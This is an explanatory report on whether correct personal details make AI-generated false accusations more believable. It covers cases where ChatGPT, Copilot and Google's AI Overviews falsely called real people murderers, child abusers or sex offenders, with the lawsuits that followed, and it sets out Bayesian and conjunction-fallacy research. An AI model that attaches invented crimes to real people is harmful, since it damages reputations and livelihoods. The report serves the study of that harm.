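# How correct personal details affect belief in fabricated claims about people

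## Partly true biographies and the terms needed to discuss them

A partly true biography is an account of a person that combines correct facts with at least one false statement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write such accounts of real people, and the false statement can be a serious accusation. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his children. It gave his home town and the number and gender of his children correctly, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy organisation that took up his case. A reader who recognises the home town may take the accusation more seriously as a result, or may give the home town no weight.

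An invented person, Maren Tolvay, will serve as the example throughout. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot who she is and gets this reply:

> Maren Tolvay was born in Halifax in 1978, went to Ashgrove School and has a degree in chemistry. She first worked for a paint manufacturer. She is now a pharmacist, lives in York, has two children and rows as a hobby. She was convicted of fraud.

The reply makes ten claims. Nine are correct, and the conviction never happened.

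| Claim about Maren Tolvay | Kind | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace is Halifax | peripheral | yes |
| Her birth year is 1978 | peripheral | yes |
| She went to Ashgrove School | peripheral | yes |
| She has a degree in chemistry | peripheral | yes |
| Her first employer was a paint manufacturer | peripheral | yes |
| Her home town is York | peripheral | yes |
| She has two children | peripheral | yes |
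| Her hobby is rowing | peripheral | yes |
| She is a pharmacist | central | yes |
| She has a conviction for fraud | central | no |

### How a language model writes a biography

A language model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next in a text. The chatbot picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts a very large collection of documents well. Biographies in such a collection tend to cover birth, schooling, work and family in much the same order, so a trained model can produce the form of a biography for anybody. Whether the content is right depends largely on what the collection contained about the person. If many pages describe Tolvay as a pharmacist, "pharmacist" becomes a likely continuation of "she works as a". If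 no page mentions her birthday, a date is still likely to follow "her birthday is", so the model outputs a plausible one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that such errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language in general, not from writing one word at a time.

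Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a procedure called *retrieval*. The system adds the documents it finds to the model's input, which makes the model more likely to generate text that agrees with them but does not guarantee it. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies from PerplexityAI, an early assistant with a search engine, against Wikipedia. One biography called the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia listed him as its Pitcher of the Week. In another case, a search error brought in material unrelated to the subject.

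The same process thus produces both correct and invented sentences, usually in equally confident prose. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave one from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005 and Llama one from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like machine learning dissertations. The chatbots had not searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

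Readers seem to get little help from the wording either. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were fluent but made up, including one about silk-making under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. When no label or sign of evidence was shown, the made-up summaries averaged 6.28 and the true one 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). The comparison is rough because the true summary in this condition was about quantum computing and the made-up ones were about silk and matcha tea, so topic may also have affected the ratings.

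Relevance, meaning how closely an answer keeps to the question, is another surface quality that was a poor guide to correctness in a test of legal answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that every model it tested scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance, but the correlation between relevance and correctness across individual answers was only 0.08. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) says that people assume an answer that "sounds right" is right.

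### Claims, sources and confidence

An *atomic claim* is the smallest statement in a text that someone can check as true or false on its own. "Born in Halifax in 1978" contains two atomic claims, since the town could be right and the year wrong. Min and colleagues used atomic claims because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Later definitions are similar. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting text, allows each claim at most one independently verifiable assertion, and *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, requires that no claim be divisible into smaller units with their own truth values.

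*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that a claim must make sense on its own and name its subject, so "She has a conviction for fraud" becomes "Maren Tolvay has a conviction for fraud". A claim goes on the list whether or not it is true.

How many claims a text contains still depends somewhat on who splits it. In a worked example, CLATTER splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts. Splitting Tolvay's biography that finely would produce more than ten claims, including the claim that she once had an employer. The table above fixes the number at ten.

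A *central claim* strongly affects what a reader thinks of the person, as Tolvay's profession and supposed conviction do. A *peripheral detail*, such as her school or her hobby, has little effect. The distinction depends on a claim's consequences, not its length or place in the text, and it can change with the reader's purpose. In the example, the reader wants to know what sort of person Tolvay is, but for a laboratory thinking of hiring her, the chemistry degree would be central. Measures of factual precision, which calculate the share of claims that a source supports, usually give the conviction no more weight than the rowing.

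A claim is *grounded* if an identifiable source about the right person supports it. If a public register of pharmacists lists Tolvay, the claim about her profession is grounded. The source must be about the right person because different people can share a name. A court record of another Maren Tolvay's conviction would be a real source, but it would not ground the claim about this one.

"Grounded" and "true" mean different things. If no document mentioned Tolvay's rowing and the model guessed it by luck, the claim would be correct but ungrounded. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents in several steps, separates the two by giving claims one of four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only the first label counts as support.

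The conviction is hard to classify with these labels. Hardly any documents state that a private person has no criminal record, so a checker with a handful of pages about Tolvay might call both the true hobby and the false conviction unverifiable. An omission can sometimes be evidence that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements, and for about a quarter of them the evidence was the whole Wikipedia page, often because it left out something it should have mentioned if true. That inference works for a film star's credits but is much weaker for a pharmacist about whom little exists in print.

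A *fabricated claim* is a false statement that the model produced without a source. Many writers call this a hallucination, but they use the word in two ways. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, and they mention a common alternative, which is output with no grounding in the training data or the user's prompt. Tolvay's conviction fits both definitions, while the lucky guess about rowing fits only the second. A conviction copied from a namesake's court record would be false but not fabricated, as the term is used here, because the model had a source and attached it to the wrong woman.

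*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. A model that attaches a probability to each atomic claim, known as *claim-level confidence*, is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the claims it marks at 90 percent are correct. One biography is too short to establish this, but Tolvay's shows a limit of the idea. Nine of its ten claims are correct, so a model that put 90 percent on every claim would match the share of correct claims exactly, but would not help a reader identify the wrong one. A useful model also has to give the conviction a lower probability than the profession.

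### Many details, familiar details and checked details

"Correct details make a text convincing" can mean that a text convinces readers because it contains many details, because the details feel familiar, or because readers have looked them up and found them right. A stranger who reads Tolvay's biography meets many details but recognises none, while her cousin recognises nearly all of them without looking anything up. A journalist who finds her birth year and degree in public records has checked two. Experiments on belief usually vary only one of these conditions, and applying a result about one to the others requires further evidence.

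Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer to a question with a long explanation, a short one or none, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, readers of long explanations scored 0.54, against 0.57 for readers who got none. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and the additional words were reasons for the answer rather than personal facts beside an accusation. Not all studies of minor details find an effect. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four by Bell and Jones (1994) in which such details had no statistically significant influence on judgments of honesty.

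Research on familiarity is much more extensive and mostly concerns repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, which is small but dependable. Participants in these studies normally judge a statement they saw earlier, or a paraphrase of it. Tolvay's cousin, by contrast, has known the home town for years but has never heard of a conviction.

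Experiments that make only part of a statement familiar are closer to Tolvay's case, but their results conflict. *The evasive truth* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier research, people who first saw a topic such as "a hen's body temperature" were more inclined to believe a full statement about it. Its own experiment, with 72 participants, showed each topic ten times for a fraction of a second and found no reliable increase in belief. Familiar details can also be false. A false rumour that Tolvay lives in Leeds would feel familiar to anyone who had heard it often enough.

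Checking is a further case, because the reader learns that the details are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied both an AI adviser's record and whether people found out about it. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions, mainly on science, logic and probability, with a chatbot instructed to argue for a given answer. They saw the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded 95 percent of students if it had been right four times before, and 61 percent if it had been wrong four times. In the experiments where students never saw the correct answers, a chatbot with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one that had always been wrong.

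These were separate answers given over several conversations, and trust may build up differently among claims in a single paragraph. People also do not always generalise from one answer to the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model would get a question right, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. It is unclear whether readers would treat a woman's home town and her criminal record as related questions because both concern her.

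The example raises three questions. The first is whether the eight correct details make a reader more likely to believe the fraud conviction. This effect is called *credibility spillover*, and it could differ between details that are merely numerous, details that feel familiar and details that the reader has checked. The second is how a model could mark, inside the biography, that a source supports "pharmacist" and that nothing supports "a conviction for fraud". The third is how to measure whether these marks are accurate enough for a reader to rely on.

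## Recorded cases of AI systems accusing real people falsely

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The complaint that noyb (2025) later filed for him quotes the whole answer. The answer described him as a Norwegian father whose two sons, aged 7 and 10, died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison, in a case that shocked the nation.

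None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. noyb describes him as a "regular person" whose job keeps him out of the public eye. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons.

| Statement in ChatGPT's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|
| He is Norwegian | yes |
| His home town is Trondheim | yes |
| He had three children, all sons | yes |
| Two of the sons were 7 and 10 | the age gap was about right |
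| Those two died in a pond in December 2020 | no |
| He murdered them | no |
| He tried to murder his third son | no |
| He received a 21-year sentence | no |
| The press covered the case widely | no |

Every statement that would decide a stranger's opinion of Holmen is false. Only minor details are correct, and some of those, such as the pond and the month, are invented too. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* lists the ages as correct, but noyb claims only that the gap between them is similar to the real one.

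Holmen said some people think there is "no smoke without fire", and he was most scared that somebody could read the answer and believe it. The complaint does not name anyone else who read the answer, and it describes the harm as something that could follow if the answer leaked in his community.

### Doubts about how the answer arose

noyb could not find a source for the story. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, which covered the case in *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025), that noyb had searched newspaper archives for another person whom ChatGPT might have confused with Holmen. The search turned up no explanation.

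Nobody has established where the correct details came from either. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name. noyb told the BBC, for its report *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that these searches produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It accepted that the searches could have influenced the answer about his children. A chatbot's input normally includes the earlier messages in a conversation, so the reply could have repeated anything Holmen had already typed about his family.

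The full conversation would help to settle this, but *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, published by The Decoder, points out that noyb released only a screenshot of the answer. noyb told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory function, which carries personal information over from previous chats, was off at the time. It also said the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but shared no evidence. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots, and none of them made the accusation. This is weak evidence against noyb, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in the meantime.

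The details could also have been lucky guesses. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a plausible setting for an invented story about a Norwegian family. If ChatGPT invented several stories about Holmen, the one that happened to match his life would probably have alarmed him most. In that case, "Trondheim" would be correct but ungrounded, like the guess about Maren Tolvay's rowing.

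ChatGPT began searching the web when asked about people, and according to noyb it then stopped making the accusation. Its answers were not immediately reliable. When TechCrunch asked in March 2025 who Holmen was, ChatGPT's first reply gave no information about him but showed photographs of several different people. The second called him a musician and songwriter whose albums included "Honky Tonk Inferno", which doesn't match anything in noyb's description of him.

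### The complaint under data protection law

noyb filed the complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. Its legal ground is Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. The article obliges anyone who processes such data to keep it accurate, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

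The accuracy rule does not require Holmen to prove that anyone believed the story, or even that anyone else saw it. It also covers less serious errors than grave accusations. noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT's fabrications, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

OpenAI said the Holmen complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. noyb's lawyers argue that such a notice cannot release a company from its duty of accuracy.

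No authority has yet decided the case. noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT, but by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, according to noyb's page on the case. The Commission still had the case in October 2026, when Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), raised the preliminary question of whether an invented statement about a real person is "personal data" at all. They say this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. They write that Holmen's full name and the elements that resembled his life identified him. The correct details may therefore help bring the story under data protection law, whatever their effect on a reader.

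### Inventions, reversed roles and mistaken identity

No real person seems to have committed the murders in Holmen's story. In other cases, the accusation was true of somebody else, and the AI system attached it to the wrong person.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. In a German television report transcribed by alugha, he reads out another answer, which described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker.

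These people were real defendants in cases Bernklau had covered, as Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains. Copilot had apparently swapped the roles of reporter and culprit. If so, the accusations were false but not fabricated in the sense used here, because the crimes came from real reports. The correct details were unusually precise. Futurism reports that Copilot gave his full name, address and telephone number, and directions to his home.

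Copilot also cited sources, but they were little help. The Decoder found that they included videos about the Nuremberg trials and of the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. Only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's own.

A Munich case from 2026 involved mistaken identity, though the victims were companies. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. The summary named the publishers correctly and drew on a real warning notice, but according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the notice concerned a different company. PPC Land reports that a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer, after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning.

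Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content, for which German law gives search engines some protection. The court disagreed, finding that the overview had combined material from several sources into an independent answer with a structure that none of the sources had. The legal question remains open in Germany because the Federal Court of Justice will consider it in an appeal from a case in Hamm (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

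Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI products had made about him since August. Several accused him of sexual assault or rape. Others claimed that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or that he pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says that all the statements are false and that the AI products also made up sources for them. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

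Robby Starbuck's complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), calls the AI's answers a false "biography". *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware judge's ruling on whether the case could go ahead, lists the disputed statements without the text around them, so it does not show how many correct details accompanied the accusations. Some of the inventions were very specific, including one with a 9mm handgun, another with a conviction in 2001, and two with an ex-wife who does not exist. A reader who took precision as a sign of truth would have been misled by these invented details.

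These cases do not show how often false accusations occur. Holmen and Bernklau discovered theirs because they looked themselves up, and a person who never looks may never find out. Reporters also have more reason to cover an invented murder than a trivial error. Calculating a rate would require counting all the answers that AI systems give about people, including the accurate ones, and lawsuits do not provide that count.

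### Defamation law and statements that are mostly true

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts in defamation cases generally ask whether the part of a statement that damages someone's reputation is substantially true, regardless of small errors or correct facts elsewhere. The importance of a claim therefore depends on its consequences, which a simple count of correct claims does not measure. If Maren Tolvay had a conviction for fraud, a wrong birth year in her biography would not matter. Since she has none, the nine correct claims in the biography do not excuse the false claim that she was convicted.

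Correct details can help the person who sues. Adams lists five things that a claimant in Delaware has to establish: that the statement is defamatory, that it reached a third party, that it refers to the claimant, that the third party would understand its damaging meaning, and that it caused injury. A correct home town or profession can help to show that the statement refers to the claimant.

The damaging part of a statement is sometimes hard to separate from the rest. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over several AI Overviews. He alleges that three of them said he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. Another said that he received ten years in prison in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that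 Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a drug "kingpin". Those denials do not cover every part of the statement about 1996. Judging it requires splitting it into separate claims and deciding how much harm the false ones do beyond the rest.

In the United States, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is awkward to apply to a language model's output, because no employee wrote the sentence. Both Starbuck and Keene rely on having warned Google. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Keene says that he complained several times from May 2025, that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error", and that false statements still continued until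 September 2026.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing general rules of this kind can deal with language models without new legislation. Adams did decide the motion on established case law. But she did not have to settle whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted, for that motion only, that it can.

### Disclaimers and the reasonable reader

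Google's main argument about readers, which it made to the court in Keene's case, was that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts because the overviews carry disclaimers, according to *Google* (2026), a report by Mealey's. The company also described the overviews as starting points for research.

OpenAI had already won a case in which disclaimers played a part, *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025. The court considered whether a reasonable reader could have taken the output as fact in its context, and whether the person who received it had believed it. The evidence both sides had gathered by then confirmed that users had seen the warnings. Walters had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, and he had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output would probably be false.

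Google relied on that decision when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case, but she refused in July 2026. She had no evidence about what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. At this early stage, a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so her ruling does not establish that any reader was misled. In September 2026, the judge in Keene's case let part of it continue and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. Neither judge decided how much protection a clearly visible warning would give.

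Adams notes that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. It is enough that a third party would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck could therefore win without evidence of credibility spillover.

### Evidence that readers acted on an accusation

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who has won three Juno Awards, suffered the clearest harm in these cases. In December 2025 he said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, had cancelled one of his concerts after confronting him with an AI Overview that called him a sex offender. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly.

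According to Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, MacIsaac objected to a summary of his life and career which stated that courts had convicted him of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He said all of these claims were false. The summary correctly described him as a musician, which the organisers of his concert already knew. He sued Google for at least 1.5 million dollars but ended the case on 29 July 2026, so no court has ruled on the summary or on Google's responsibility for it. Neither side immediately explained why the case had ended when 105.9 The Region (2026) reported the news in August.

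Starbuck describes two readers, neither of whom he has named. One woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He also alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, but that figure came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he accused of constant falsehood. Adams let the figure stand for the time being because it was possible that the system had tracked its users correctly.

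The cancelled concert shows that an AI summary can cause somebody to lose work, but not that the correct parts of the summary made the accusation more believable. The organisers might have cancelled even if they had read only the accusation, or they might have wanted to avoid a risk while they checked it. Nobody knows how Starbuck's two readers would have reacted to the accusations without the rest of the biography, either. To isolate the effect of the correct details, a researcher would have to show comparable readers the same accusation with and without those details.

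## When correct details should raise belief in a claim

If such an experiment found that readers believe an accusation more when correct details surround it, they could still be reasoning well. People often judge a source by the statements they can check, then trust it on the ones they cannot. Probability theory shows when this is reasonable.

### Bayes' rule and a source of unknown quality

*Bayes' rule* describes how evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it compares two hypotheses:

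> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose someone reads Maren Tolvay's biography without knowing where it came from, and thinks the source is equally likely to be well informed or ill informed. A well-informed source gets each detail right with probability 0.95, and its accusations are true with probability 0.9. For an ill-informed source, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The reader's initial belief in the fraud conviction is therefore 0.50, the average of 0.9 and 0.1.

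The reader then looks up Tolvay's birth year, school and home town, and all three are right. Each correct detail has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.17, so three of them raise the odds that the source is well informed from 1:1 to about 31.8:1, a probability of about 0.97. Belief in the conviction is now 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.88.

Belief in the conviction rose only because the source now seems better informed, since none of the details the reader checked concerned the conviction itself. Credibility spillover can therefore be rational. The calculation assumes that an ill-informed source would have to get each detail right separately. If it could have copied all three from one page, the second and third would be weaker evidence that the source is well informed.

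*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two more general models of this reasoning, in which a person revises belief in a claim and trust in its source at the same time. These models are meant for people who cannot check anything and must judge a report by how well it fits what they already believe. An implausible accusation therefore lowers their trust in its source.

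The simpler model, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that a reliable source is always right and that an unreliable one answers by tossing a coin. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Tolvay has a conviction for fraud, asks a source whether she has one, and is told yes. If the reader was 97 percent sure that the source was reliable, belief in the conviction should rise to about 40 percent, while trust in the source should fall to about 39 percent. If the reader was only 50 percent sure, belief should rise to just 3 percent. Trust gained through correct details can therefore greatly increase belief in an accusation, even one that seems far-fetched.

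### Sources that know the details but invent accusations

The calculation with two kinds of source assumes that a source that is accurate about details is also accurate about accusations. Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes this too, because it uses a single measure of reliability for everything the source reports. A third kind of source, an *embellisher*, might get each detail right with probability 0.95 but invent accusations, so that they are true with probability only 0.1. If the reader initially thinks all three kinds of source are equally likely, belief in the conviction starts at about 0.37 and reaches only 0.49 after three correct details.

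| Correct details found | Belief in the conviction, without embellishers | Belief in the conviction, with embellishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Correct details still raise belief a little because they make an ill-informed source unlikely. They don't help the reader tell a well-informed source from an embellisher, because both get details right equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1). Even if the reader checked all eight peripheral details in Tolvay's biography, belief would not rise above 0.50.

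The result depends heavily on how common the reader thinks embellishers are. If they were a tenth as likely as well-informed sources, enough correct details would raise belief to about 0.83. Correct details cannot show how likely the source is to be an embellisher, but a record of the source's past accusations could. If the source had accused three other people, all correctly, belief in Tolvay's conviction would rise from 0.37 to 0.90 before the reader checked any details about her.

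A language model can embellish, generating a plausible sentence about a criminal record even if its training data covered only Tolvay's profession and home town. A person who knew Tolvay's school, first employer and hobby would probably have heard about a conviction too, so believing a source because it gets such details right works for acquaintances but may fail for chatbots.

Details that anyone could look up are also uninformative. If Tolvay's school and home town appear on a public profile, a source without access to her criminal record is as likely to get them right as one with access. Details that the user has already typed into the conversation, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen may have done, are equally uninformative.

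American courts have faced the same problem with anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), police had confirmed everything important in a tip about a suspect except that he had a gun. A Florida appeal court had accepted this as enough to stop and search him, according to a US Department of Justice brief, but the state's supreme court overturned that decision because the police could verify only the innocent details. The US Supreme Court also found the tip insufficient. It reasoned that an accurate description of someone's appearance and location helps the police find the right person but does not show that the informant knows about a hidden crime, and that the tip had to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality".

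Details of the alleged crime can count for more. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a tip deserves greater weight if the informant describes the wrongdoing explicitly and in detail and reports having seen it. That reasoning applies better to human witnesses than to language models, because a model has witnessed nothing. It can also generate details of a crime as easily as a home town, as the answers about Robby Starbuck showed.

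### More plausible but never more probable

An added detail can also make a story more convincing when nobody has checked it. This can lead to a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*, which means judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The probability that A and B are both true can never exceed the probability that B is true:

> P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

"Tolvay has a conviction for fraud and had gambling debts" cannot be more probable than "Tolvay has a conviction for fraud", because every case that fits the longer statement also fits the shorter one. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the reader judged the accusation alone after learning, as new evidence, that some details were correct. The gambling debts are unconfirmed and are part of the statement being judged.

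Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule by telling 171 students a story about John P., a meek, married businessman with two children and an old conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. The students ranked four possible findings from most probable (1) to least probable (4). Three were the same for everyone: he was a child molester, a spy who sold secrets, or a drug addict. For 86 students, the fourth was that he had killed one of his employees. For the other 85, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police".

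Students gave the killing an average rank of 2.90 with the motive and 3.17 without it. With the motive, 50 percent ranked the killing as more probable than drug addiction, compared with 23 percent without it. But John P. could have killed an employee for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence, so the version with the motive had to be less probable.

The motive helped explain the killing, whereas Tolvay's rowing does not help explain a fraud, and this difference seems to matter. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, a review of the research, describes a 2013 experiment by Tentori and colleagues about a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three descriptions: an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Most had judged owning an umbrella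 more likely than giving music lessons. Yet the music lessons, which fit the violin degree, accounted for 83 percent of the answers that showed the fallacy.

The conjunction fallacy is therefore better evidence about the effect of invented motives and circumstances than about that of correct but unrelated details. It gives some reason to expect that mentioning gambling debts would make Tolvay's supposed fraud more convincing, but little reason to expect that mentioning her home town would.

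### Whether people misunderstand the question

Critics argue that participants in such experiments are sensibly answering a different question. The debate has centred on another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, which describes Linda as an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which cannot be the more probable.

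Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday language. People expect the information they receive to be relevant, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical, so they can reasonably take it as a question about what fits her. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke limited German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical explanation. However, because the students explained the word after ranking the statements, some may have chosen an explanation to match their answer.

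Participants might also take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. This reading cannot explain the result for John P., where each student saw only one version of the killing.

The main reply to the ambiguity of "probable" is to replace the word with a bet, because anyone who wants to win should choose the more probable event. Tversky and Kahneman offered participants a bet in a question that contained neither "probable" nor "and". Participants would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, which made the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the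 longer one.

Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) also used bets in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, and found that betting instructions did not make the fallacy less frequent. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson reminded participants that a combined bet paid only if both events happened, and many still broke the conjunction rule. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) used the critics' own method to test whether people misread "and", and reported results that contradict the critics' findings.

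According to the review of the research, misunderstandings somewhat inflated the original rates, but a suitable story can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgments. Wording also makes a large difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25 percent did. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think such improvements occur because "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable". Slowing down may also help. In Marshall and Meins (2026), *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, adults who thought aloud committed the fallacy less often when judging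 descriptions of people, though not when judging a game of chance.

Bovens and Hartmann offer a different defence, based on the source's reliability. Suppose a reader thinks a source has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, a home town is 90 percent likely to be right, and an accusation is 20 percent likely to be true. In their model, if the source reports only the accusation, the reader should think it about 43 percent likely. If the source reports both, the home town raises trust in the source enough that the reader should think it about 52 percent likely that both are true. This does not break the conjunction rule, because the reader has heard one report in the first case and two in the second.

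*Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) tested whether this explains what people do. Under the model, adding another likely statement to a combination should produce more fallacies, and adding an unlikely one fewer. Among 60 students, the fallacy rate was 60 percent for the ordinary combination, 60 percent with an extra likely statement and 45 percent with an extra unlikely one, and the differences could have been due to chance. The test was weak because each group had only 20 students, and they did not find the "likely" addition especially likely. The violin experiment is also evidence against the explanation, under which a likely detail such as an umbrella should have raised trust the most.

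### Rival accounts of why details might persuade

The Bayesian calculation describes how people should reason about sources, not necessarily how they do. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could make Tolvay's conviction more believable, and only the first resembles this calculation.

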